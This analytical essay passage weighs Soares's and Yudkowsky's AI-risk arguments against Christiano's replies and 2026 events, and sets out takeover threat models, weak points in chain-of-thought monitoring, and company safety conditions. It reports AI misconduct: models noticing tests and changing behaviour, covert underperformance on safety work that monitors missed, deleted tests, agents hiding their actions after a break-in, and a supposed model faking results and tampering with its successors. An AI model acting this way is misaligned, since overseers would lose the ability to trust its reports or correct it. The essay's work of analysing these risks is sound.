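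Soares thinks capabilities survive because they have an "attractor". Systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. Getting better at almost anything therefore moves a system towards the same general competence. The system could use that competence for many different goals, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the ones its developers intended. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but can't correct a goal that matches the developers' in every test and differs elsewhere, because that goal never produces an error. A competent system also has a reason to get round its restrictions, because it can achieve less of almost any goal if it is switched off.

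Both men rely on human evolution, the one known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that individuals and their relatives pass on. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and those urges served fitness. When humans became able to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their aim, and they use condoms to have sex without having children.

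Soares said he was summarising his position more than arguing for it. He said a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could only hope to recognise those thresholds when they came. Better answers to moral questions would not. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

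Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and several colleagues made the idea easier to assess by separating its main claims: an AI's capabilities generalise to many domains, the alignment techniques that worked before then stop working, and people fail to step in, because the change is too fast or because they notice it but can't repair the alignment in time. They treated two further claims as optional, that all the capabilities generalise together and that they do so in a sudden jump. A gradual turn would therefore be enough to cause disaster if the alignment techniques failed and nobody replaced them.

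The group also suggested two ways this might happen. An AI might do most of its learning outside training, for example by writing documents to itself, much as human culture now changes faster than human genes. Methods that adjust the model during training would then miss most of what it learned. Or its skills might improve steadily but all be held back by the lack of one thing, such as knowledge of its own situation. When it gained that knowledge, all of those skills would become more effective at once.

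### Can researchers learn before the critical try?

A week after Yudkowsky's list appeared, Paul Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it before it is too late. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly confused the need to succeed on the first critical try with a different claim, that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study them. For Christiano, having a single critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder, because companies can run useful experiments but nothing compels them to do so or to act on the results.

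He made a similar reply to item 13, arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. They die if they fail to solve it, but solving it lets them go on to study the problems that deception would have hidden.

Christiano also doubted the leap. He argued that no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to align a weak system and then carry that alignment over to a very strong one, since they can keep training the system as it becomes more intelligent. He expected early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine them in large projects, at first alongside many people. He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He guessed that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour.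 But the breeding might still break down at abilities far beyond ours, a much more tentative conclusion than Soares's but still a concern for anyone planning to build a superintelligence.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and offers a gloomier replacement. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them the ability to learn and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped, and goes away. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptive pills and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. Byrnes calls it silly to ask whether she would be pleased, since he invented her and could give her any aim. But she would be surprised, and a developer who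 left AGIs to learn and invent on their own might be too.

Byrnes thinks the turn comes when AIs can produce ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without limit. In mathematics, software can do the selecting by checking proofs. Business strategy, moral philosophy and AI safety have no such checker, and people working on them rely on their sense of what is plausible and coherent. Byrnes expects AI to acquire that sense too, and then to keep opening up options that nobody had in mind when training it.

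Byrnes also gives the opposite case, made by Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI that learned this preference could apply it to plans its teacher would never have thought of. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If humans stay involved in each discovery, they can give feedback on new options as they arise. He is not confident that humans will stay involved, and is mostly pessimistic.

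*reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (lc, 2026) compares some of these predictions with events, going through Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply item by item. lc, a pseudonymous writer who is not an alignment researcher, was surprised to come away with a much better opinion of Christiano's forecasts. Companies do train models on many short tasks, and people do use them as collaborators in science and engineering. AI already does a lot of AI research, yet progress has been gradual. So developers only need methods that get them from each model to the next, rather than methods that aligned GPT-3 and still work on GPT-5.4.

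Commenters replied that a small step can still cross a threshold. One imagined a series of models that each pass their safety tests, until one that is only slightly better than the last fakes its results, waits for the company to deploy it internally and tampers with the training of its successors. This is the gradual turn that Krakovna's group allowed for. Four years of steady progress are evidence against a sudden jump in ability, but much weaker evidence about whether alignment will last.

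Deception has also started to appear. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). So the problem in item 13 has arrived while people can still study it, as Christiano said it could. But unless they solve it, their tests for every other problem will be less reliable, which was Yudkowsky's worry. Another commenter on lc's review said that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that this is becoming less safe to assume. Compared with 2022, foresight looks easier for the problems that have already appeared but harder for any that come later.

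### Christiano's warning

There may be little time to find the rest. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano began the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly after. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano's host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, was also alarmed at how little time remained.

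Constantin reports that Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%. Christiano also told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The two figures imply that he thinks such a system would have about a 30% chance of taking over, assuming that a takeover that soon would require one.

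Christiano, Yudkowsky's best-known critic, had already written in 2022 that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that it might happen as an abrupt coup. He had also said that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, so this does not mean he has come round to Yudkowsky's side. He objected to how confidently Yudkowsky ruled out solutions. The lectures present the danger as more immediate but do not settle that dispute. A takeover as he defines it need not kill everyone, so his percentages are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

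### The hard bits

Soares considers alignment a normal scientific problem, roughly as hard as others humanity has solved many times. One of his least favourite misconceptions of his views is that he thinks it is extraordinarily hard. He complains that almost nobody is working on the central parts of the problem, which is why he expected "death by problem not assailed".

In a companion post, Soares reviewed the main research plans of 2022, mostly through invented conversations with the people behind them. He asked how each plan would handle what he calls the hard bits, which are keeping an AI aimed at a chosen target and keeping it willing to accept correction through the sharp left turn.

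Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed training AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answered that nobody knows how to make an AI whose abilities have taken off keep pursuing even a very simple target, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas truthfulness depends on what the listener believes and on what counts as misleading, so the plan requires solving a harder version of the same problem.

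Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge, would train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows. Developers could then catch the AI considering deception and train it not to. Soares thought the AI's concepts would outgrow the second system once its capabilities began to generalize rapidly, much as a brain scanner that could decode an ape's vision would not help much in following a mathematician's thoughts about topology. If the second system improved equally fast, developers would have to keep that system honest instead. Eric Drexler proposed avoiding AGI by splitting the work among many narrow services. Soares expected the services either to be too weak to matter or to include one with enough general intelligence to raise the alignment problem again.

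Soares was more favorable toward interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He wanted much more of it but doubted that it would go deep enough in time. John Wentworth was investigating whether very different minds arrive at the same natural concepts. Soares said this would solve a big part of the problem if Wentworth's main hypothesis were right, but he didn't think it was. He was no more hopeful about the theoretical work that MIRI itself supported, which he expected to take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

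Soares acknowledged that he had probably misrepresented some of these plans, and he showed few of the conversations to the people in them. A bigger difficulty is that most of his verdicts depend on the sharp left turn being real. If AIs gain their abilities mainly through training, then catching deception and training it out is work on the central problem. Soares accuses his colleagues of assuming the hard problem away, but they could reply that he assumed it existed.

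Christiano agreed that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most important problems. But he thought Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss an idea because one version of it failed, when future researchers could choose a better version. He added that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, just as worries about it can. If five independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked. Soares partly granted this. He would start to think the odds were favourable if a couple of hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans, each as good as Wentworth's, but he saw only a handful of such plans. And if the sharp left turn defeats every approach for the same reason, trying five adds little to the chance that one will work.

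Far more people work on alignment now than when Soares wrote in 2022, so this condition looks a little easier to meet, though he would still ask how many of them are working on the right thing. Christiano does not think they have a solution. Patel summarizes him as believing that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. Better ways to grade models' work and stop them from gaming the grades should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will solve the problem themselves.

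### Work that more people can't speed up

Soares illustrated the condition about time with an example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years come in four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but adding a fifth doesn't help, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

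If AGI is 26 years away and the four people start now, they finish with a year to spare. Suppose some research would complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work but bring AGI two years closer. AGI would then arrive in 24 years, a year before the long pieces are finished, and everyone would die with more than 99% of the work done. Soares was answering people in AI companies who said their research was good overall because it helped alignment more than it advanced AI capabilities.

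Soares expected some parts of alignment research to take years and to be hard to divide among people. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without going off to think for years. Fields often begin with slightly wrong concepts, and it can take a new generation, trained on those concepts but young enough to see past them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a huge effort in the last five years before AGI will not be enough. Many people can easily share the work of observing how present models behave, but Soares thought this was not true of developing a theory of minds, which he saw as the bottleneck.

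The example usefully shows that people and time are different resources, but losing two years is fatal in it only because of the numbers Soares made up. If the long pieces took 20 years, losing two years would do no harm. If nobody knows how long they take, the loss is serious but not certain to be fatal. Suppose each piece is equally likely to take any time from 15 to 35 years, independently of the others. The chance that all four are ready is then about 9% within 26 years and about 4% within 24. The example also assumes that all four pieces are necessary, that nothing people learn from experiments can shorten them, and that humans do the thinking.

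In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers don't finish in a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a real vision of how to solve alignment tended to pursue a new direction. Wentworth's arrival, for example, sped up neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano. Assistants might make one visionary twice as fast. But if every path takes 30 years, adding visionaries doesn't produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first visionary began.

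Soares conceded that real paths differ in length, so new people help at least a little. They could help a lot. If a path were equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 years, one researcher would need 30 years on average, while the fastest of nine would need 14. Like Soares's example, this calculation assumes that every path eventually leads to a solution. It also assumes that everyone else recognises the solution when somebody reaches it.

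The biggest change since then is that humans may not do all the thinking. An AI that thought fifty times as fast as a person could do 25 years of pure thought in six months. But in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that a project can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes. Some computations in experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results.

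Trammell expects AIs to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of education, which might produce a large one-off improvement. Copies of one model could presumably also share a research vision, which Soares had found very hard to get people to do. But copies also share their mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

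He is writing mainly about research that makes AI more capable, where the same limits would delay the danger. Those limits would help safety overall only if alignment needed less serial work than capabilities do, and Soares believes it needs more. For human researchers, the condition about time is much harder to meet than it looked in 2022. A 25-year project that began that year would still have 21 years to run, and Christiano is talking about the next three years.

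### Models to study

Soares's last condition in this group was that researchers do significant work without an AGI to learn from. Researchers now have something much closer to an AGI than they had in 2022. lc reports that current models are far better than lc at security research, and can read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. Researchers can also study real cases of deception and of models gaming their tests, which they previously had to imagine. This condition has become a good deal easier to meet, provided that the remaining problems also show up in models like these.

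AI models can also do some of the alignment research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had reduced ten well-defined alignment failures in small models. A commenter on lc's review thought that automated research had so far produced stronger published results in safety than in making AI more capable. The commenter attributed this partly to many safety experiments needing much less computing power, which lets the agents make more attempts. Christiano had predicted in 2022 that AI would become useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous, and this is good evidence for his prediction.

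But somebody had to identify and define those failures before agents could work on them. In Soares's example, work of that kind belongs to the 900 person-years. Commenters on lc's review argued about the other 100 person-years. One said that models are still bad at conceptual research, and that companies don't know how to make them much better at it without also improving everything else, including their dangerous capabilities. lc answered that companies can train models on useful parts of the job, such as spotting misbehaviour in records of other models' actions.

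A plan to have AIs solve alignment also depends on whether the models try, so it needs a reliable way to tell when they are holding back. One commenter on lc's review complained that leading models often pursue the appearance of success, and another replied that they now cheat less often in crude ways, such as deleting the tests a program is supposed to pass. In November 2026 OpenAI found that a model had covertly underperformed on safety work and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

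## What would the organisation building AGI have to get right?

Even if alignment researchers find a method that works, the company that builds the first AGI must choose it over methods that only seem to work, and have time to use it before a competitor deploys something worse. Soares's last seven conditions are about what happens inside that company. The first teams with access to AGI must care about alignment in the right ways. Management must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, quite possibly while its experts disagree, and very likely under immense social and time pressure. Staff must be able to detect danger signs, and may need a lot of standing in the company for anyone to act on what they find. The team must not split in a way that takes AGI technology to another organisation. It must not leak the technology during development, and before AGI exists it must not leak the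 insights that put it ahead.

Splits and leaks do harm by shortening the lead. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to align its system. If staff leave with ideas that save the rival four months, the lead shrinks to five months and the company runs out of time. The same would happen if the rival had started only five months behind. The three conditions about splits and leaks are therefore mostly reasons why the earlier condition about time might fail, and anyone who has already allowed for a short lead should not count them again in full. Soares himself says that keeping insights private matters insofar as it lengthens the lead.

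### Ways to spend a lead

A company's lead in building AGI only matters if it has a use for the extra time. Soares and Yudkowsky expected the first AGI developers to keep discovering faults that would force them to redesign or retrain large parts of the system. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (2022), which Soares wrote in July 2017, imagines a company called DeepAI that has pushed towards AGI as fast as it reasonably could, using neural networks, a great deal of data and reinforcement learning. Its system isn't dangerous yet, but if DeepAI ignored the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Each of the list's 17 lettered entries describes something that might make DeepAI stop.

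In the first entry, the staff want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks a forbidden kind of thought. To build one, they have to recognise the thought in the system's internal activity. The thought may be in a form that nobody can read for a long time, or that simple classifiers can't sort. It may arise from many scattered parts working together rather than in one place. The system may also change its internal language faster than the staff can update their tools, and slowing the change may cripple the system. Or there may be nowhere in the code to attach a monitor without making everything intolerably slow. DeepAI would then have to rebuild much of the system just to find out what the system was thinking.

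Developers later found a partial way round this problem. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. But this advantage may not last. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak had been investigating why this had happened in OpenAI's Astra models. The letter gives no measurements, but it quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also described this kind of monitoring as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

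In another entry, the staff realise that the system's objectives don't match theirs and try to give it new ones. DeepAI trained the system by rewarding it on many tasks, with enough data on each to show how close it was getting. Now the staff want it to make a nanofabricator, a machine for building things at the scale of molecules, but they have too few examples of almost-working nanofabricators to reward it for getting closer.

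The system may already have a concept of a nanofabricator that the staff could use directly, but they would need a tool to find it and might keep selecting something slightly different. Even with the right concept, they would have to connect it to whatever drives the system's behaviour. There may be no central mechanism to connect it to, only a large collection of processes that together happen to earn reward. Soares gives the example of one part that stores its results in a certain place, and another that retrieves them from there only because doing so has helped to earn reward. If the staff change the goal, the second part may stop retrieving them.

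This example holds up less well today than the one about alarms. Developers can now describe a new task to a model in ordinary English, and it usually understands what they mean without anyone having to locate the concept inside it. But a model can understand an instruction without adopting it as a goal, as OpenAI's discovery of covert underperformance on safety work suggests. Part of Soares's example still applies, because it is hard to change a system's goals when nobody knows which of its processes determine them.

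When Soares published the list, he warned readers not to treat it as representative of the problems or as an attempt to list them all. By then it looked narrow to him, like the first things one person had thought of on a particular day. He complained that people often mistook a few such examples for MIRI's whole theory, then assumed MIRI must hold strange beliefs that made those particular failures likely.

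He also thought the list made the situation look too good, because it describes a team that could align its AI fairly easily if not for a few faults. He expected the real trouble to come earlier and to be more embarrassing. The team would have a huge set of numbers that it didn't understand. Its tools would give it brief glimpses of the AI's shallower thoughts, which would show that the AI was trying to kill everyone, and nobody would know how to change that. The team could train only against the tool itself, which would teach the AI to plot where the tool can't detect it. Extra months would help only if the team could use them to learn how the system works.

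### The standard MIRI had in mind

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), written in 2017, describes the kind of organisation that might cope with building AGI. In a comment under it, Bensinger quoted a 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy, which calls a project "operationally adequate" if it protects its work from spies and thieves, keeps its research results to itself, has trustworthy people in charge, and is committed to the common good. It must also have enough resources, give alignment heavy priority, and have a "security mindset", which roughly means assuming that a design is unsafe until there is a good argument that it isn't. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of these requirements, though it saw various ways one could.

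MIRI also wanted such a project to understand its AGI unusually well. The developers should be able to say which problem each part of the system works on and how the parts interact, much as the builders of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen holes. They would have to choose a suitable design well in advance, because MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years. A note added in 2022 to Soares's list of faults says that the developer should hope to reach AGI with a lead of more than a year, and that its methods should be closer to NASA's than to those of ordinary machine learning.

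No leading company meets this standard in 2026, because none has a lead of more than a year and none can explain what each part of its best model is doing. However, MIRI designed the standard for a single project that would have to build AGI before everyone else and then use it to stop them. A company working under an international agreement to slow down could manage with a smaller lead and less secrecy. It would still need to understand its system, though how completely depends on whether Yudkowsky is right that ordinary testing will miss important problems.

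The standard also helps to explain what Soares meant by caring about alignment "in the right ways", which his list leaves undefined. MIRI was asking for people who expect their own solution to fail and who control enough of the project to act on that expectation. Plenty of people at the leading companies care, and according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 open letter about controlling the pace of development. Signing the letter is evidence of concern, but not that the signers expect their own solution to fail or have that much control over the project.

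### Telling real solutions from fake ones

In software, removing a symptom is usually far easier than fixing its cause. Soares warned that a team with good detectors could remove one symptom after another until the detectors stopped going off, and still have an AI that was unsafe to run. A manager who saw only the test results could not tell whether the team had fixed the cause.

OpenAI has acknowledged a version of this problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, it added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The failures that remained, evidence that the model could tell when it was under test, and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring also matter. So the company can distinguish a clean test from a safe model, but it is less clear whether it would refuse to release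 a profitable model on those grounds.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to the judgement that management needs. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers were strongly confident. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, gave the researchers' answer 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert.

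With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so 60% is not clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals came from different research questions, which means it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals addressed the same question, and a manager choosing between two fixes for one fault faces that kind of choice. Eighteen pairs are too few to show much, but Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that in these cases models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question.

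For now people run the companies, so the human results bear more directly on Soares's condition. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Discussion, together with leaving out the less confident judgements, raised it to 68%, and removing close calls as well raised it to 77%. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A company can therefore improve its judgement with little effort by having its experts talk to one another. But if the experts all shared a mistaken idea about alignment, they could agree perfectly on a fake solution, which is roughly what Soares thought most of the field was doing.

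A commenter under the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the experts seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. A serious review would probably do better. But Soares was worried about hurried decisions, and real managers would be judging finished systems that may be trying to pass.

Companies also hope to have AI choose among research ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small experiments, predict which would succeed and rank them. A separate program then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged 194 of the results sound, valuable and new. The experiments the models ranked first matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better choices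 than whichever experiment the model had written down first. The auditors were AI models too, so their favourites may not have been the best experiments. Still, the result suggests that a company could get many good proposals from AI well before it could rely on AI to pick the right one.

### Danger signs and the people who see them

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records: METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research. Their report revealed much about the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This is evidence that people can recognise danger signs when a company lets them look. However, the groups examined the records after the attack, and NPR reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to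 hide what they had done.

Somebody who sees a danger sign also has to be able to make the company respond. OpenAI's safety staff had trouble with this well before 2026. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led its team for preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI until both left in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and distributed its work among other groups, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported, and Leike publicly accused OpenAI of investing too little in that work. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI had moved to another job, was at one point the only person there with a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it concerns the kind of standing that Soares had in mind.

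The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is better documented. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang managed safety programmes. The dismissals became public on 1 October, and a week later the three published their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

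Wang said that OpenAI fired her for having access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company gave her the access for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three thought the stated reasons were pretexts. They feared that their former colleagues would be afraid to raise concerns, and that OpenAI might use the affair to restrict METR's access.

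OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. It has not published the details, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which of the two accounts is right.

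On either account, the case suggests that Soares's conditions are hard to meet. If the researchers are right, people close to the company's worst known safety failure could lose their jobs for discussing it with the investigators OpenAI had brought in. If OpenAI is right, three trusted members of its safety staff repeatedly mishandled confidential information, although the company did enforce its rules. The dispute also shows that Soares's conditions can conflict with each other. Outside evaluators are useful because they learn what is going on inside a company, but secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. A developer that tightens its security may therefore make it harder for staff to raise the alarm, unless it tells them clearly what they may share and with whom, as the researchers asked OpenAI to do.

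### Splits and leaks

OpenAI has already split in the way Soares feared. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence soon after leaving in 2024. None of them could take an AGI with them, but they took years of experience building large models. Anthropic is now one of the competitors that keep OpenAI's lead short.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Running a leading company gave them far more influence than they could have had as unhappy employees, but the split added another developer that would have to join any slowdown. People with strong views about alignment are especially likely to leave a company that ignores them, so a developer that gives its safety staff little standing also risks losing its lead.

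Security has also been a source of conflict for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, said he wrote a memo about how poorly the company protected its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage. By his account, relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident and received an official warning for it. This is only his side, but Anthropic's recent decision to delay a training run, partly to protect its weights, suggests that a leading company still considers its security inadequate.

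*Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* advises developers not to publish research that makes AI more capable. It even advises against announcing that something can be done while keeping the method secret, because a rival that knows an approach works can stop wasting effort on approaches that don't. The post concedes that unpublished results get out eventually, so secrecy only delays their spread.

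On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about OpenAI's Astra model and concerns about how well people could monitor it. Korbak and colleagues say that they were not the source and that the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that are harder to monitor. Such a leak could reduce OpenAI's lead and make it harder for the companies to show restraint together.

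Competitors can also learn from a stronger model that a company sells by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing how its makers produced them, so it is less damaging than theft of the weights. A company could prevent most distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would then lose the income that pays for the next one.

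### How much does a partial failure matter?

None of this trouble has been fatal so far, and a critic could say that most of these conditions are matters of degree. Safety staff may have some influence, but less than they should. A leak may shorten a company's twelve-month lead by two months. OpenAI could clarify its rules, keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and regain some of the trust it lost in October. Soares's wording is compatible with this, since he says only that the people who see danger signs "might need" very large amounts of social capital.

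The faults that could slow down DeepAI add up in the same way. Suppose that each of the 17 entries independently has a 10% chance of happening and would delay the team by three months. The chance of at least one is about 83%. But a team with an eight-month lead would still be ahead after two, and the chance of three or more is only about 24%. Soares calls the entries "highly disjunctive", which is true of the ways in which a team might lose some time, but it doesn't follow that any one of them would use up the whole lead.

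The illustration is probably too optimistic, because many of the entries have a common cause. If nobody can read the system's thoughts, the team can't build alarms, find the right concept or trace a fault to its source. However, fixing that cause could solve several problems at once, and Soares's list includes the possibility that the team spends months making the whole system more transparent.

Recovery is much less likely if management mistakes a fake solution for a real one and deploys an AGI that can kill everyone. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try applies fully to that decision. But a company can give itself several chances to catch the mistake beforehand. If its own safety staff, a separate internal team and an outside evaluator each independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fake solution, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one of them did. There would also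 be a 37.5% chance that exactly one of them objected, though, and management would then have to believe that one over the two that had approved the release.

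## Does it matter whether one lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival?

Soares's sixteen conditions are all things that must go right. The year before he published them, Joseph Carlsmith had listed things that must go wrong and estimated a far lower risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith released a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) in April 2021, when he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funded work on catastrophic risks. According to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works at Anthropic on Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

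### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is about what he calls APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

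He estimated the chance that by 2070 such systems would take control from humanity without anyone intending it, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He split the event into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

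| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that everything so far holds | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would behave safely in use than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
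| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The result is about 5%. Most of the safety comes from the possibilities that APS systems may not be feasible by 2070 and that safe ones may not be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build a system that behaved well in the situations it would actually encounter. He also expected warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, and thought that a disaster of that size, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control.

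He asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high guesses for every premise gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

Bensinger had responded to the draft by restating its 5% risk of disaster by 2070 as 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by then, which he called "an awful lot of confidence". The two statements are equivalent, but the restatement makes what sounded like a warning sound like a reassurance that needs defending.

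Yudkowsky once described the 80% in the second row as the chance that anybody would try to build agentic AI, and he accepted a correction. The premise is about strong incentives to build a narrower class of system, and Carlsmith thought it might fail if collections of specialised tools could do most of the work. In late 2026, with companies competing to sell AI agents, the premise looks close to certain. Treating the first two rows as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four figures gives about 10%. But those figures should probably rise too. Carlsmith was hopeful about alignment partly because 50 years is a long time to work on it, and if such systems arrive early, most of that time is lost.

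### Soares's review

Soares reviewed the report in November 2021 in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, working mainly from a shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix. That version has three premises: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Soares's were about 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%, and he thought even that was too low.

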